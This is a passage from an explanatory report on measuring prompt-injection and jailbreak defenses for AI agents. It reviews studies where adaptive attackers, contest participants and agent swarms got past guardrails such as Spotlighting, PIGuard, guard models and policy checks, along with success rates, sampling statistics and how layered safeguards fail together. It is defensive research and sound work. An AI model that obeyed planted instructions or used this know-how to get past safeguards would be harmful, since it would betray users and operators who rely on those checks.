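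The attacks were 55 fixed texts in eight categories. The largest category, direct commands to ignore earlier instructions, mostly failed even without a guard. All three defenses scored 0%, including a simple filter whose patterns came from the same attack set. The filter's score is weak evidence of how it would handle attacks it has not seen. The tie with the more elaborate defenses suggests that the attack set was too easy to reveal differences between the defenses.

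In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025) used a larger set of 847 cases, made by varying 200 templates, to test seven models that answer questions from retrieved documents. A content filter, stricter prompts and a check on responses together cut attack success from 73.2% to 8.7%, an attenuation of 0.88. The defense also flagged 5.7% of harmless documents.

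This average depends on the mix of attacks. The content filter alone cut the success rate of basic attacks by 78% but cut that of advanced attacks by only 42%, so it is less effective than the average suggests against an attacker who skips the basic ones. Both teams acknowledge that they did not test attackers who adapt to the defense.

### The October 2025 retest

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defenses against adaptive attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the defenses target prompt injection, while others target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model produce harmful material. The original papers reported near-zero attack success for most of the defenses.

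| Type of defense | Defense | Benchmark | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | AgentDojo | Above 95% |
| | RPO | HarmBench | 96–98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | HarmBench | 100% |
| | StruQ | Instruction-following tasks | 100% |
| | Meta-SecAlign | AgentDojo | 96% |
| Filter models | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | AgentDojo | 90% or more |
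| | PIGuard | AgentDojo | 71% |
| Secret checks | Data Sentinel | OpenPromptInject | Bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | AgentDojo | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

AgentDojo simulates agents that use tools such as email and calendars. HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests, and OpenPromptInject contains text tasks without tools. Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking defenses across these benchmarks.

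The retests covered attackers with three levels of access: the model's internals, its outputs and their probabilities, or its outputs alone. All had ample computing power. On AgentDojo, an automated attacker had up to 800 queries for each of 80 scenarios. Against the filter models, it also saw the filter's confidence score, which an outsider often would not see.

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching both use the prompt to keep the model on the user's task. Attack success rates against them rose from as low as 1% under static attacks to above 95% under adaptive ones. The 1% was for Spotlighting on Meta-SecAlign, a model already trained to resist prompt injection. Without Spotlighting, that model's static rate was 5%, so the static test gives Spotlighting an attenuation of about 0.8, based on a drop from roughly four successes to one. Under adaptive attack, the success rate was 96% without Spotlighting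 and 99% with it.

Results for one ordinary model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, allow a fairer comparison:

| Guardrail | Static success | Adaptive success | Static attenuation | Adaptive attenuation | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | – | – | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0.07 | 0.01 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0.30 | 0.05 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0.13 | 0.06 | 72% |
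| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0.07 | 0.10 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 1.00 | 0.11 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 39% |

MELON and PIGuard both look perfect in the static test. Under adaptive attack, PIGuard is clearly stronger, but the agent completes about half as many tasks with it. The Protect AI figures leave out some attack goals that its filter blocked for unrelated reasons, so they are less comparable.

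A guardrail's attenuation also depends on the model. Spotlighting had almost no effect on Gemini, but on GPT-5 Mini it reduced the adaptive attacker's success rate from 75% of scenarios to 47%, an attenuation of 0.37. The static attacks never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even without a guardrail, so they cannot be used to calculate attenuation for that model.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants beat all 40 challenges. On 29 scenarios that both people and the automated attacker attempted, the automated attacker succeeded in 69%, the best individual in 75%, and the participants collectively in 100%.

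The share of contest entries that succeeded is a poor measure of a guardrail, because participants differed in skill and chose how much effort to put into each challenge. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of entries succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% succeeded with it, but this does not show that Spotlighting made attacks easier.

### LLMail-Inject and what detectors stop

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) describes a larger contest that recorded where each attack failed. Over two phases, 839 participants made 461,640 attempts to hijack a simulated email assistant by sending it an email, as in EchoLeak. An attempt succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the email, no detector flagged it, and the assistant then called its email tool with the right recipient and text. Participants knew which defense they faced and learned which of these steps each attempt had passed.

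The organisers recorded tool calls even for emails that a detector had flagged. In the first phase, the results were:

| | Emails | Called the tool | Called it with the right details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 180,000 | 7,200 (4%) | 3,000 |
| Flagged | 183,000 | 34,000 (19%) | 21,400 |

Fewer than 1% of all submissions therefore succeeded end to end. The tool-call counts show that much of this was due to the detectors catching attacks, rather than the model resisting them. The detectors flagged only about half of all emails, but 83% of those that made the assistant call the tool.

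Emails that escaped detection were also much less likely to work. Abdelnabi and colleagues see a trade-off between evading a detector and persuading the model. Multiplying the share of emails not flagged (50%) by the overall tool-call rate (11%) ignores this trade-off and gives about 20,000 unflagged tool calls, almost three times the real number. Part of the gap may come from pooling results across levels, because some levels used only Spotlighting, which never flags anything.

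Success per submission also counts all the failures of teams that were still learning. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore report the share of teams that eventually beat a defense, and how many attempts those teams had made before their first success:

| Detector | Tool-calling attacks caught on replay | Teams that beat it | Average failed attempts first | False alarms on real office email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
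| Text classifier | 60–68% | 60% | 89 | 0% |
| TaskTracker, which monitors the model's internal activity | 76–95% | 44% | 159 | 4–6% |
| Language model as judge | 99.4% | 32% | 506 | 5% |

The team shares are for GPT-4o mini on the one level where the attacker also had to extract a figure from another email. The attempt figures are averages over all levels. When the organisers replayed the first phase's attacks, the judge missed 0.6% of those that had made the model call the tool, but about a third of the teams that attacked the judge directly got past it. The replay is a static test because most of those emails had targeted a different defense.

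### One defense, many testers

Other researchers have since retested Meta-SecAlign, and its results show how much they depend on who runs the test. *LocalAlign* (2026), *SecOPD* (2026) and *PISmith* (2026) each introduce a new defense or attack and use Meta-SecAlign for comparison. Their tests used different tasks and sometimes different sizes of the model.

| Tester | Type of attack | Attack success |
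|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign's developers | Static | 2% |
| Nasr and colleagues | Static | 5% |
| | Adaptive, up to 800 queries | 96% |
| Abdelnabi and colleagues | Replayed contest emails | 32% |
| *LocalAlign* | One adaptive method | 2.4% |
| | Another adaptive method, on unfamiliar documents | 56% |
| *SecOPD* | Static | 28.9% |
| | Basic adaptive | 5.5% |
| | Attacker trained against the model | 94% |
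| *PISmith* | Three search methods | 11–21% |
| | Attacker trained against the model, one try | 87% |

A test described as adaptive can still be easy to pass. In *SecOPD*, the basic adaptive attack did worse than the static one. The gap between static and adaptive results can also be much smaller than in the October retest. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a rise from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones, averaged over several defenses on a small model.

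Even in a static test, counting every failed attack as a successful defense can be misleading. *Heads of Security* (2026) compares a published attack success rate of 0.5% for Meta-SecAlign with 5% under a different prompt layout. In the published format, 90–95% of the model's outputs were invalid, so many attacks failed because the agent wasn't working properly.

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), co-written by two of Meta-SecAlign's developers, Sizhe Chen and David Wagner, acknowledges adaptive attack success rates above 95% and attributes them partly to training on weak, fixed attacks. The team trained a new model on attacks that a search program optimised during training. When they ran Nasr and colleagues' attack themselves, it succeeded within 800 attempts in 8.8% of scenarios against the new model, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. The new model performed about as well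 as an undefended one on harmless tasks. This is good evidence that training can raise resistance to known kinds of adaptive attack, though a different attacker might still do better.

### Controls that follow fixed rules

Nasr and colleagues left out agents that plan all their actions before reading any outside text. Instructions planted in that text cannot change the plan, so the attack would have failed in most of their scenarios because of how these agents are designed. Such agents suit fewer tasks, but because they were left out, the retest does not show that every kind of guardrail is weak.

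Two 2026 tests examined defenses that enforce fixed rules outside the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a policy. Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to get around it succeeded 2.6% of the time. Since that attack did worse than the fixed ones, it was not a very demanding test. The researchers used one small model and one attack template, and say stronger attacks remain untried.

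Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tried to extract secrets from a model's instructions. An output filter that blocked any text copied from those instructions allowed no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks. However, the scoring program also looked for copied text, so a leak in any other form could have passed the filter and gone uncounted. Zero is therefore not a reliable estimate of the filter's failure rate.

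### The strongest attacker or the cost to break

These results leave open which attacker an exploitability score should assume. Nasr and colleagues argue for the strongest, one who knows the defense and has no artificial limit on computing power. This is a long-standing principle in security, since defenders can't count on attackers lacking knowledge or resources. They set out to test whether each defense could be broken and explicitly did not study how hard it was to break. They accept that filters can still block unsophisticated attackers.

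The opposing view is that an operator can limit attackers by restricting the number of requests, banning accounts that keep triggering a filter and keeping the model's internals secret. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues took this approach in *PubDef*, before the October retest, which Sitawarin also worked on. They proposed relying on secrecy and the detection of repeated queries to stop most attacks, so that the model itself would have to resist only attacks prepared on a public model and tried once on the target. Chen and colleagues likewise note that their test favors the attacker, who knows the user's request and the harmless data around the planted text.

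On this view, a defense is better the more effort it takes to break. In Deep and colleagues' tests, all five defenses that depended on a model eventually failed, but input screening lasted 39 rounds of ten attacks and a version of Prompt Sandwiching lasted 277. Recording only whether each defense broke would miss that difference. A limit of 1,000 requests per account would have stopped the attack on Prompt Sandwiching but not the one on input screening. Each defense faced only one such campaign, so the exact order could be partly due to chance.

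In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of finding one jailbreak that works on more than 75% of harmful requests in a given field, such as cybersecurity. The cost was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could give only a lower bound on the cost for those models.

Those prices assume an attacker who combines known techniques at random. About 6% of random combinations worked on Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of those experts assembled. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target, so their lower bounds do not apply to an adaptive attacker.

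Cost estimates can also go out of date as attackers get better tools. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, had teams of AI agents attack Google's Gemini models, with safeguards outside the models turned off. The share of scenarios they broke depended on both the attacking model and its budget:

| Attacking model and budget | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon |
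|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 queries | 27% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 150 queries | 66% | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 320 queries | 90% | 34% |

A team that had tested Gemini 4 Argon with only the weaker attacker would have concluded that 150 queries were never enough. This supports testing with the strongest attacker available, even when an operator expects to limit queries.

Whether limits work depends on how the attack reaches the system. A ban can stop a user who is trying to extract secrets through a chat window, but not someone who plants text on a web page and has no account with the firm. Such an attacker may get little feedback from the real agent but may still be able to practice on a copy.

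### Node scores for one filter

The invoice agent shows how the two views change a node score. Suppose it runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard as its input filter and behaves as the agents in AgentDojo did. It still reads a hostile page in 2% of tasks and loses $5,000 to each successful attack.

The automated attacker broke 71% of scenarios despite PIGuard, with a median of 46 queries for those it broke. An attacker limited to 46 queries would therefore have broken about 36%. Without a guardrail the median was 13, so the same attacker would have broken more than half.

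| Assumed attacker | Success without PIGuard | Success with PIGuard | Residual risk per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static attacks | 30% | 0% | $0 |
| Adaptive, cut off after 46 queries | Over 50% | About 36% | $36 |
| Adaptive, up to 800 queries | 100% | 71% | $71 |
| Any break means no credit | 100% | 100% | $100 |

The last row applies the strongest-attacker view most strictly, since Nasr and colleagues do not consider a defense robust if any adaptive attack defeats it. That standard is too strict for ranking nodes because it treats PIGuard and Spotlighting as equally useless. The adaptive rows are also rough because they count a scenario as broken after one success. Using them in the node-risk product therefore assumes that the successful attack text will work again on the real agent.

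*TRACE* (2026) defines cost to break as the attacker's average budget divided by the success rate, and compares the result with that of the undefended system. If every broken scenario took the median number of queries and every unbroken one used all 800, PIGuard would raise the figure from 13 to about 370 queries per success, or 29 times. But Nasr and colleagues found that their attacker usually made little progress after 100 to 200 queries. An attacker who gave up at 200 with the same success rate would need about 130 queries per success, ten times the undefended figure. A cost-to-break figure therefore needs a stated stopping point, and it cannot replace attack success in the node-risk product.

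The agent's memory had a risk of $10 per task. Only the static score would rank the memory ahead of the model for repair, so here the firm can decide without settling the dispute about attackers. It still has to estimate the memory's risk against the same attacker, because comparing one node's adaptive score with another's static score would make the node with the harder test look worse.

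## Repeated attempts and small samples: agents tested with and without guardrails

An attacker who fails once can often try again, so a guardrail's effect on a single attempt may not predict its effect on a persistent attacker. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) examined both single and repeated attempts in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*. In their first test, a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, summarised documents containing a planted instruction to call a harmless tool. The model called the tool in 20 of 144 attempts without a guardrail and in 18 of 144 with protective instructions in its prompt. A gap at least this large would be common even if the instructions had no effect (p = 0.86).

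The team had assumed in its simulator that a guardrail would cut a 50% success rate to about 18%. The real guardrail cut it only to 46% against the most effective of the six attack types. When the team put the measured rates into the simulator, an attacker who knew the most effective type succeeded within ten tries 99.8% of the time without the guardrail and 99.5% with it.

### Policy checks, detectors and approval steps

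In a second test, the team used Qwen2.5-1.5B and the larger Qwen2.5-7B as agents in 13 simulated tasks, with 156 attacks on each model for every defense. Some defenses tried to keep the model from obeying planted text. Others were policy checks on each tool call, like Progent's. The table gives the share of attacks that achieved their goal:

| Defense | 1.5B, one try | 7B, one try | 1.5B, ten tries | 7B, ten tries |
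|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% | 99% | 100% |
| Prompt guardrail | 65% | 55% | 91% | 85% |
| Prompt guardrail and spotlighting | 42% | 40% | 84% | 60% |
| Spotlighting and a detector | 10% | 0% | 38% | 0% |
| Policy: checks on the details of each call | 9% | 22% | 23% | 23% |
| Policy: only the calls the task needs | 1% | 8% | 8% | 8% |

The one-try columns average over attack types. For the ten-try columns, the team assumed that the attacker picks the best type against each defense, and calculated the result from the success rates on individual tasks.

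The prompt guardrail again did almost nothing for the small model, but its attenuation was 0.36 on the larger one.

With the strictest policy check in place, the two models still obeyed the planted text and proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of episodes, but the check blocked nearly all of those calls. Every attack that got through belonged to one task, in which the attacker wanted a false statement in a report that the agent was allowed to write. A rule about permitted calls can't detect that kind of attack. The attack success rates were also low partly because the scoring program decided what counted as an attack using the same list of permitted calls as the policy.

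The small model completed 71% of harmless tasks with this check, up from 50% without it, because the check also stopped the model's own unauthorised calls. Adding spotlighting and the detector reduced completion to 44%. The larger model completed nearly every harmless task in all these conditions.

The detector figures in the table come from real runs, but the earlier re-run of the simulator assumed a detector that caught 60% of attacks. Under that assumption, 86.5% of attackers beat the small model within ten tries, compared with 38% in the second test, so the assumption was too pessimistic for these attacks. None of the attacks adapted to the detector, so the larger model's zeros apply only to static attacks.

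The study's results on approval steps are all simulated, with no human reviewers. Aljumaily and colleagues assumed a reviewer who at first catches 90% of bad requests and catches fewer when tired or asked repeatedly. Without a policy check, a fully hijacked model that kept sending requests always got a severe action approved. Even a tireless reviewer failed in 92.6% of episodes, because a 10% chance of a mistake adds up over many requests. Automatically denying every request after the first cut the failure rate to 17%.

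A reviewer who saw only the most severe calls made no difference when added after the strictest policy check, because the check had already blocked all of those calls. But sending milder calls for review whenever the agent had read untrusted text reduced the hijacked model's success rate from 23% to 9%.

### Success over n attempts

If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

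success within n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a guardrail lets through 1% of attacks and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of getting through at least once.

Attenuation shrinks as attempts accumulate. The invoice agent's guardrail lowers attack success from 30% to 6% per hostile page, an attenuation of 0.8. Over ten hostile pages, the guardrail lowers the chance that at least one attack succeeds from 97% to 46%, an attenuation of about 0.5. Over 50 pages, that chance is 95% even with the guardrail.

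The right success rate for the node-risk product depends on how losses arise. If each successful page costs the firm another $5,000, the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of pages, and the guardrail still prevents 80% of it. The per-attempt rate is then correct, because the reach probability already accounts for each page that arrives. If the attacker wants a secret that can leak only once, the analyst should use the success rate for a whole campaign and set reach to the probability that someone mounts one. Multiplying a ten-attempt success rate by the reach probability for single pages would count the repetition twice.

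### Attempts that are not independent

The formula usually overstates the success of an attacker who keeps sending the same prompt. Suppose one prompt in 100 always works on a model and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1%. An attacker who tries all 100 prompts is certain to succeed, but one who picks a prompt at random and sends it 100 times has a 1% chance. In the first Qwen test, the chance that the model would obey at least once in ten unguarded tries was 99.6% if the tries were independent, and 93.6% if the attacker kept resending the same prompt.

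Differences between tasks have a similar effect. On Qwen2.5-7B, 8% of attacks got past the strictest policy check. Every one of the 12 attacks on one task succeeded, and none succeeded on the other 12 tasks. Applying the formula to the average would predict 55% success within ten tries, but the correct figure is still 8%, because more tries do not help on the other tasks.

Results for Anthropic's Claude models are also lower than the formula gives. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on a benchmark by Gray Swan. The technology news site VentureBeat gives rates for Opus 4.6 when it operates a computer through its graphical interface. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on another Gray Swan test.

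| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured success | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The formula is fairly close for 10 or 15 attempts but poor for 100 or more, probably because the attacker has by then broken the easy scenarios and the remaining ones resist most further attempts. Working backwards from the 100-attempt rate is just as unreliable. An analyst who knew only that attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 63% of the time within 100 attempts would infer a single-attempt rate of 1%, less than a quarter of the measured rate. A scorer should therefore use a rate measured at the number of attempts the expected attacker can make.

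### Intervals and sample sizes

A measured rate also has to be precise enough to support a ranking. Suppose the firm tests its guardrail with 100 hostile pages and six succeed. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion, and it works well even when successes are rare:

```
      p + z²/2n  ±  z √( p(1−p)/n + z²/4n² )
      --------------------------------------
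                   1 + z²/n

p = measured rate, n = attempts, z = 1.96 for 95% confidence
```

For six successes in 100 attempts, the interval runs from 2.8% to 12.5%, so the model's residual risk could be anywhere from about $2.80 to $12.50 per task. The memory's risk is $10, so the firm can't be sure it should repair the memory first. With 24 successes in 400 attempts, the measured rate is the same, but the interval narrows to between 4.1% and 8.8%. The model's risk is below $10 across that whole range, so the firm should repair the memory first.

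The first Qwen test was too small to prove that the prompt guardrail was useless. Attacks succeeded 20 times without the guardrail and 18 times with it, an attenuation of 0.1. The 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so the guardrail could have raised attack success by more than half or halved it. The test was still large enough to reject the simulator's assumption, which implied about six successes with the guardrail.

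Even if every attack in a test fails, the true success rate could be above zero. Its upper bound is the largest p that would produce n straight failures at least 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. After 100 failed attacks, the true rate could be as high as 3%, and after 20 it could be about 14%. For the invoice agent, 20 failed attacks would be too few to determine whether the model or the memory comes first, because the risk could still be as high as $14 per task. About 30 failed attacks would be enough.

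Showing that a guardrail lowers a rate takes more attempts than estimating the rate roughly. For an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each arm of the test (guardrail off and guardrail on) needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

| Success without guardrail | Success with guardrail | Attenuation | Attempts per arm |
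|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0.5 | 55 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.5 | 430 |
| 2% | 1% | 0.5 | 2,300 |

The same attenuation is much harder to detect when attacks rarely succeed against the unguarded system, which is a good reason to test guardrails with attacks that often do. Confirming an effect as small as the one in the first Qwen test would take about 9,300 attempts per arm.

Small tests can reveal large effects. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) tested a defense that paraphrases each request before the model sees it, on 20 jailbreak prompts per model. On Mistral-7B, successful attacks rose from 10 to 12, a difference the researchers call too small to support a strong claim. On Llama-3.1-8B, they fell from 9 to 1, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the defense did nothing. However, in the wider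 study the automated judge had counted some of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals as successful attacks, and a larger sample would not correct such errors.

All these calculations assume independent attempts, so repeated attacks in one test environment provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If testers make m attempts in each environment and results within an environment have a correlation of r, the effective sample size is the total number of attempts divided by 1 + (m − 1)r. With 100 attempts per environment and a correlation of only 0.05, 3,000 attempts are equivalent to about 500 independent ones.

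### Published results for deployed products

The clearest published comparisons with safeguards off and on are for Anthropic's products. VentureBeat reports that the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, which describes the model's safety tests, breaks results down by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. A later VentureBeat article gives the rates for Opus 4.8 from that model's May 2026 card. The Opus 4.5 row repeats Anthropic's browser-extension results for comparison.

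| Model | Setting | Attempts and measure | Without safeguards | With safeguards | Attenuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Browser extension | 100 per environment, share that succeed | 8.0% | 1.4% | 0.83 |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical computer use | 200, chance that at least one succeeds | 78.6% | 57.1% | 0.27 |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser agent | Share of single attempts that succeed | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.98 |

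The two rows measure different things, so the increase from 0.27 to 0.98 does not prove that the safeguards improved. A safeguard that stops most individual attempts can still look weak when the attacker gets 200 attempts.

An analyst also cannot use the 0.5% for Opus 4.8 to calculate the share of browser environments that an attacker would eventually break. If attempts were spread equally across the 129 environments tested, all the successes could have come from one environment where about 65% of attempts worked, and less than 1% of environments would be vulnerable. If every environment instead had the same 0.5% rate, 100 attempts in each would break about 39% of them. The system card separately reports the share of environments where at least one attempt succeeded, and a firm that expects persistent attackers should use that figure.

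With safeguards on and the model's extended reasoning turned off, no attack on Opus 4.8 succeeded in any of the 129 environments. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 2.3% for the share of similar environments that the same attacker could break. To lower that bound much, testers would need new environments rather than more attempts in the same ones.

For Opus 4.5, the sample was large enough to show that the improved safeguards helped, but not that the older ones did. Anthropic made roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts per condition. Even with 3,000 independent attempts in each, the confidence interval for the older safeguards' drop from 8.0% to 7.6% would run from a fall of 1.8 percentage points to a rise of 1.0, so their attenuation of 0.05 is indistinguishable from zero. The improved safeguards' drop to 1.4% would remain clear even if the 3,000 attempts were equivalent to only 500 independent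 ones.

For Opus 4.6, the setting mattered more than the safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, it resisted all 200 attack attempts without safeguards. On a graphical interface, 200 attempts usually succeeded even with safeguards. The smaller Haiku 5.5 shows the same weakness. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that most of the model's remaining vulnerability on a Gray Swan benchmark was in graphical computer use.

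Most of the prompt-injection tests of Haiku 5.5 excluded Anthropic's production safeguards, so they estimate how exploitable the model is by itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 shows that the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test reported, but the tests of coding and computer-use agents also excluded the production safeguards. A customer can use these results as a baseline, but can't calculate from them how much protection the safeguards add.

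According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covers prompt injection only for connectors, which link the model to outside services, and only with attacks OpenAI already knew. Its robustness score is therefore a static result for one part of an agent. The agent-swarm tests of Google's Gemini models left out the safeguards outside the models, so they can't be used to estimate attenuation either.

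Comparisons between developers have the same limitation. In the figures Schneier quotes, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. A firm could reasonably use these rates to choose a model, but not to score the guardrails it adds.

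## Seven safeguards in one stack: whether their effects multiply

Many agents have several guardrails at the same node. An analyst who has tested each one separately still needs a success rate for the combination, and usually gets it by multiplying the individual rates. If two filters each let through 10% of hostile pages, together they let through 1%, but only if the second does as well on the pages the first one missed as on the rest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out this calculation for a system with four layers of defense, and notes that everyone recommends layers without saying how much each one helps.

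### The independence assumption

Two guardrails fail independently if a miss by one leaves the chance of a miss by the other unchanged. When they don't, the share of attacks that gets past both depends on how strongly their failures are correlated. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation for two guardrails that check the same input:

share past both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

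Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each lets through alone, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. For two filters that each let through 10%, the square root is 0.09:

| Correlation ρ | Calculation | Share past both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.01 + 0 × 0.09 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 | 5.5% |
| 1 (identical misses) | 0.01 + 1 × 0.09 | 10% |

Suppose the invoice agent uses two such filters, and its model obeys 30% of the hostile pages that get past them. The residual risk is then 30 cents per task if the filters fail independently and $1.65 if ρ is 0.5. A node with a risk of $1 would be repaired before the model in the first case and after it in the second.

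Engineers met the same problem in critical systems that run two separately written programs side by side, so that one can still work if the other fails. If each program fails once in 1,000 demands and the failures are independent, both will fail on the same demand only once in a million. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, report that claims of independence are rarely if ever correct. In experiments, program versions failed together far more often than independence predicts, although the combined systems were still much more reliable on average than single versions.

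Failures with a shared origin are called common-cause failures. The origin may be a power supply or a misunderstanding shared by two teams, but it can also be the input. Littlewood and Strigini show that two detectors can be independent on every particular attack and still have correlated failures overall, because some attacks are harder for both to catch. Suppose half of all attacks are crude, and each detector misses 1% of them. The other half are subtle, and each detector misses 19%. Each detector then misses 10% on average, and multiplying the averages suggests that 1% of attacks get past both. The actual share is (0.01² + 0.19²) ÷ 2, or 1.8%. An attacker who sends only subtle attacks gets 3.6% of them through.

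### Seven safeguards, tested one at a time

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around two small open models, Vicuna-7B and the more cautious Llama-2-7B. For each of 100 harmful requests, they used an automated search to find a working jailbreak prompt, adapting the search to each safeguard separately. They ran every search three times with different random seeds. They then repeated the study with a second type of attack, in which a language model reads the target's replies and rewrites its own prompts.

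The table gives the results for Vicuna. Each attack success rate covers 300 attempts, and the last column covers 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to the harmful ones.

| Safeguard | What it does | Success, automated search | Success, rewriting model | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text the model finds improbable | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
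| Token-anomaly check | Blocks unusual surface patterns | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Early-layer probe | Classifies the model's internal activity at an early layer | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Middle-layer probe | Does the same at a middle layer | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds instructions that encourage refusal | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Perturbation vote | Runs several altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
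| Guard model | Uses a separate model to judge prompts and answers | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

Five of the seven safeguards had no detectable effect on the automated search, since their rates fall within the margin of error around 0.74. The perturbation vote had a small effect, and the guard model stopped almost everything.

The rewriting model used about a thirtieth of the search's budget and did much worse against the undefended model, yet it got past the guard model about six times as often. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that it turned requests into something the guard classified as harmless. The guard's attenuation, measured against the undefended rate for the same attack, was 0.96 for the search and about 0.13 for the rewriting model. The refusal-priming prompt, by contrast, did nothing against the search but cut the rewriting model's success from 0.22 to 0.07, the best result of the seven.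 The small budget doesn't explain that drop, because the attack on the undefended model had the same budget.

An analyst therefore can't multiply the figures for two safeguards if they were measured against different types of attack, because the product would describe an attacker nobody tested.

### Three ways to fail together

Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that people confuse three quantities when they ask whether safeguards fail together. The first is whether the same harmful requests succeed against both safeguards when the attacker writes a separate prompt for each. The second is whether both safeguards miss the same prompt, which the formula describes. The third is the attacker's success rate against the assembled stack, which is what an operator actually faces.

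These can differ widely. Suppose one prompt gets a harmful request past safeguard A and a different prompt gets the same request past safeguard B. The safeguards share a weak spot in that the request can get past either one. But if B would block the first prompt and A the second, neither prompt gets past both. The attacker might still find a third prompt that does. Safeguards in a sequence can also change the input to later ones, as the refusal-priming prompt and the perturbation vote do, so even a perfect measurement of joint misses on fixed prompts would not be enough to determine how the stack performs.

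### The no-defense control

For the first quantity, the correlations looked high, ranging from 0.49 to 0.65 among the 15 pairs that exclude the guard model. A reader could easily conclude that these safeguards share blind spots.

To check, the team compared separate runs of the same search against Vicuna with no safeguard, as a control. Requests that succeeded in one run tended to succeed in the others, with an average correlation of 0.62, because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. No pair of safeguards had a correlation more than 0.026 above the control, while the three control comparisons differed from one another by up to 0.094. After the team adjusted for how easily each request succeeded on the undefended model, the average correlation between safeguards fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

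The test found no shared weakness in the safeguards beyond what the requests and the search would produce anyway, but this does not show that the safeguards are independent.

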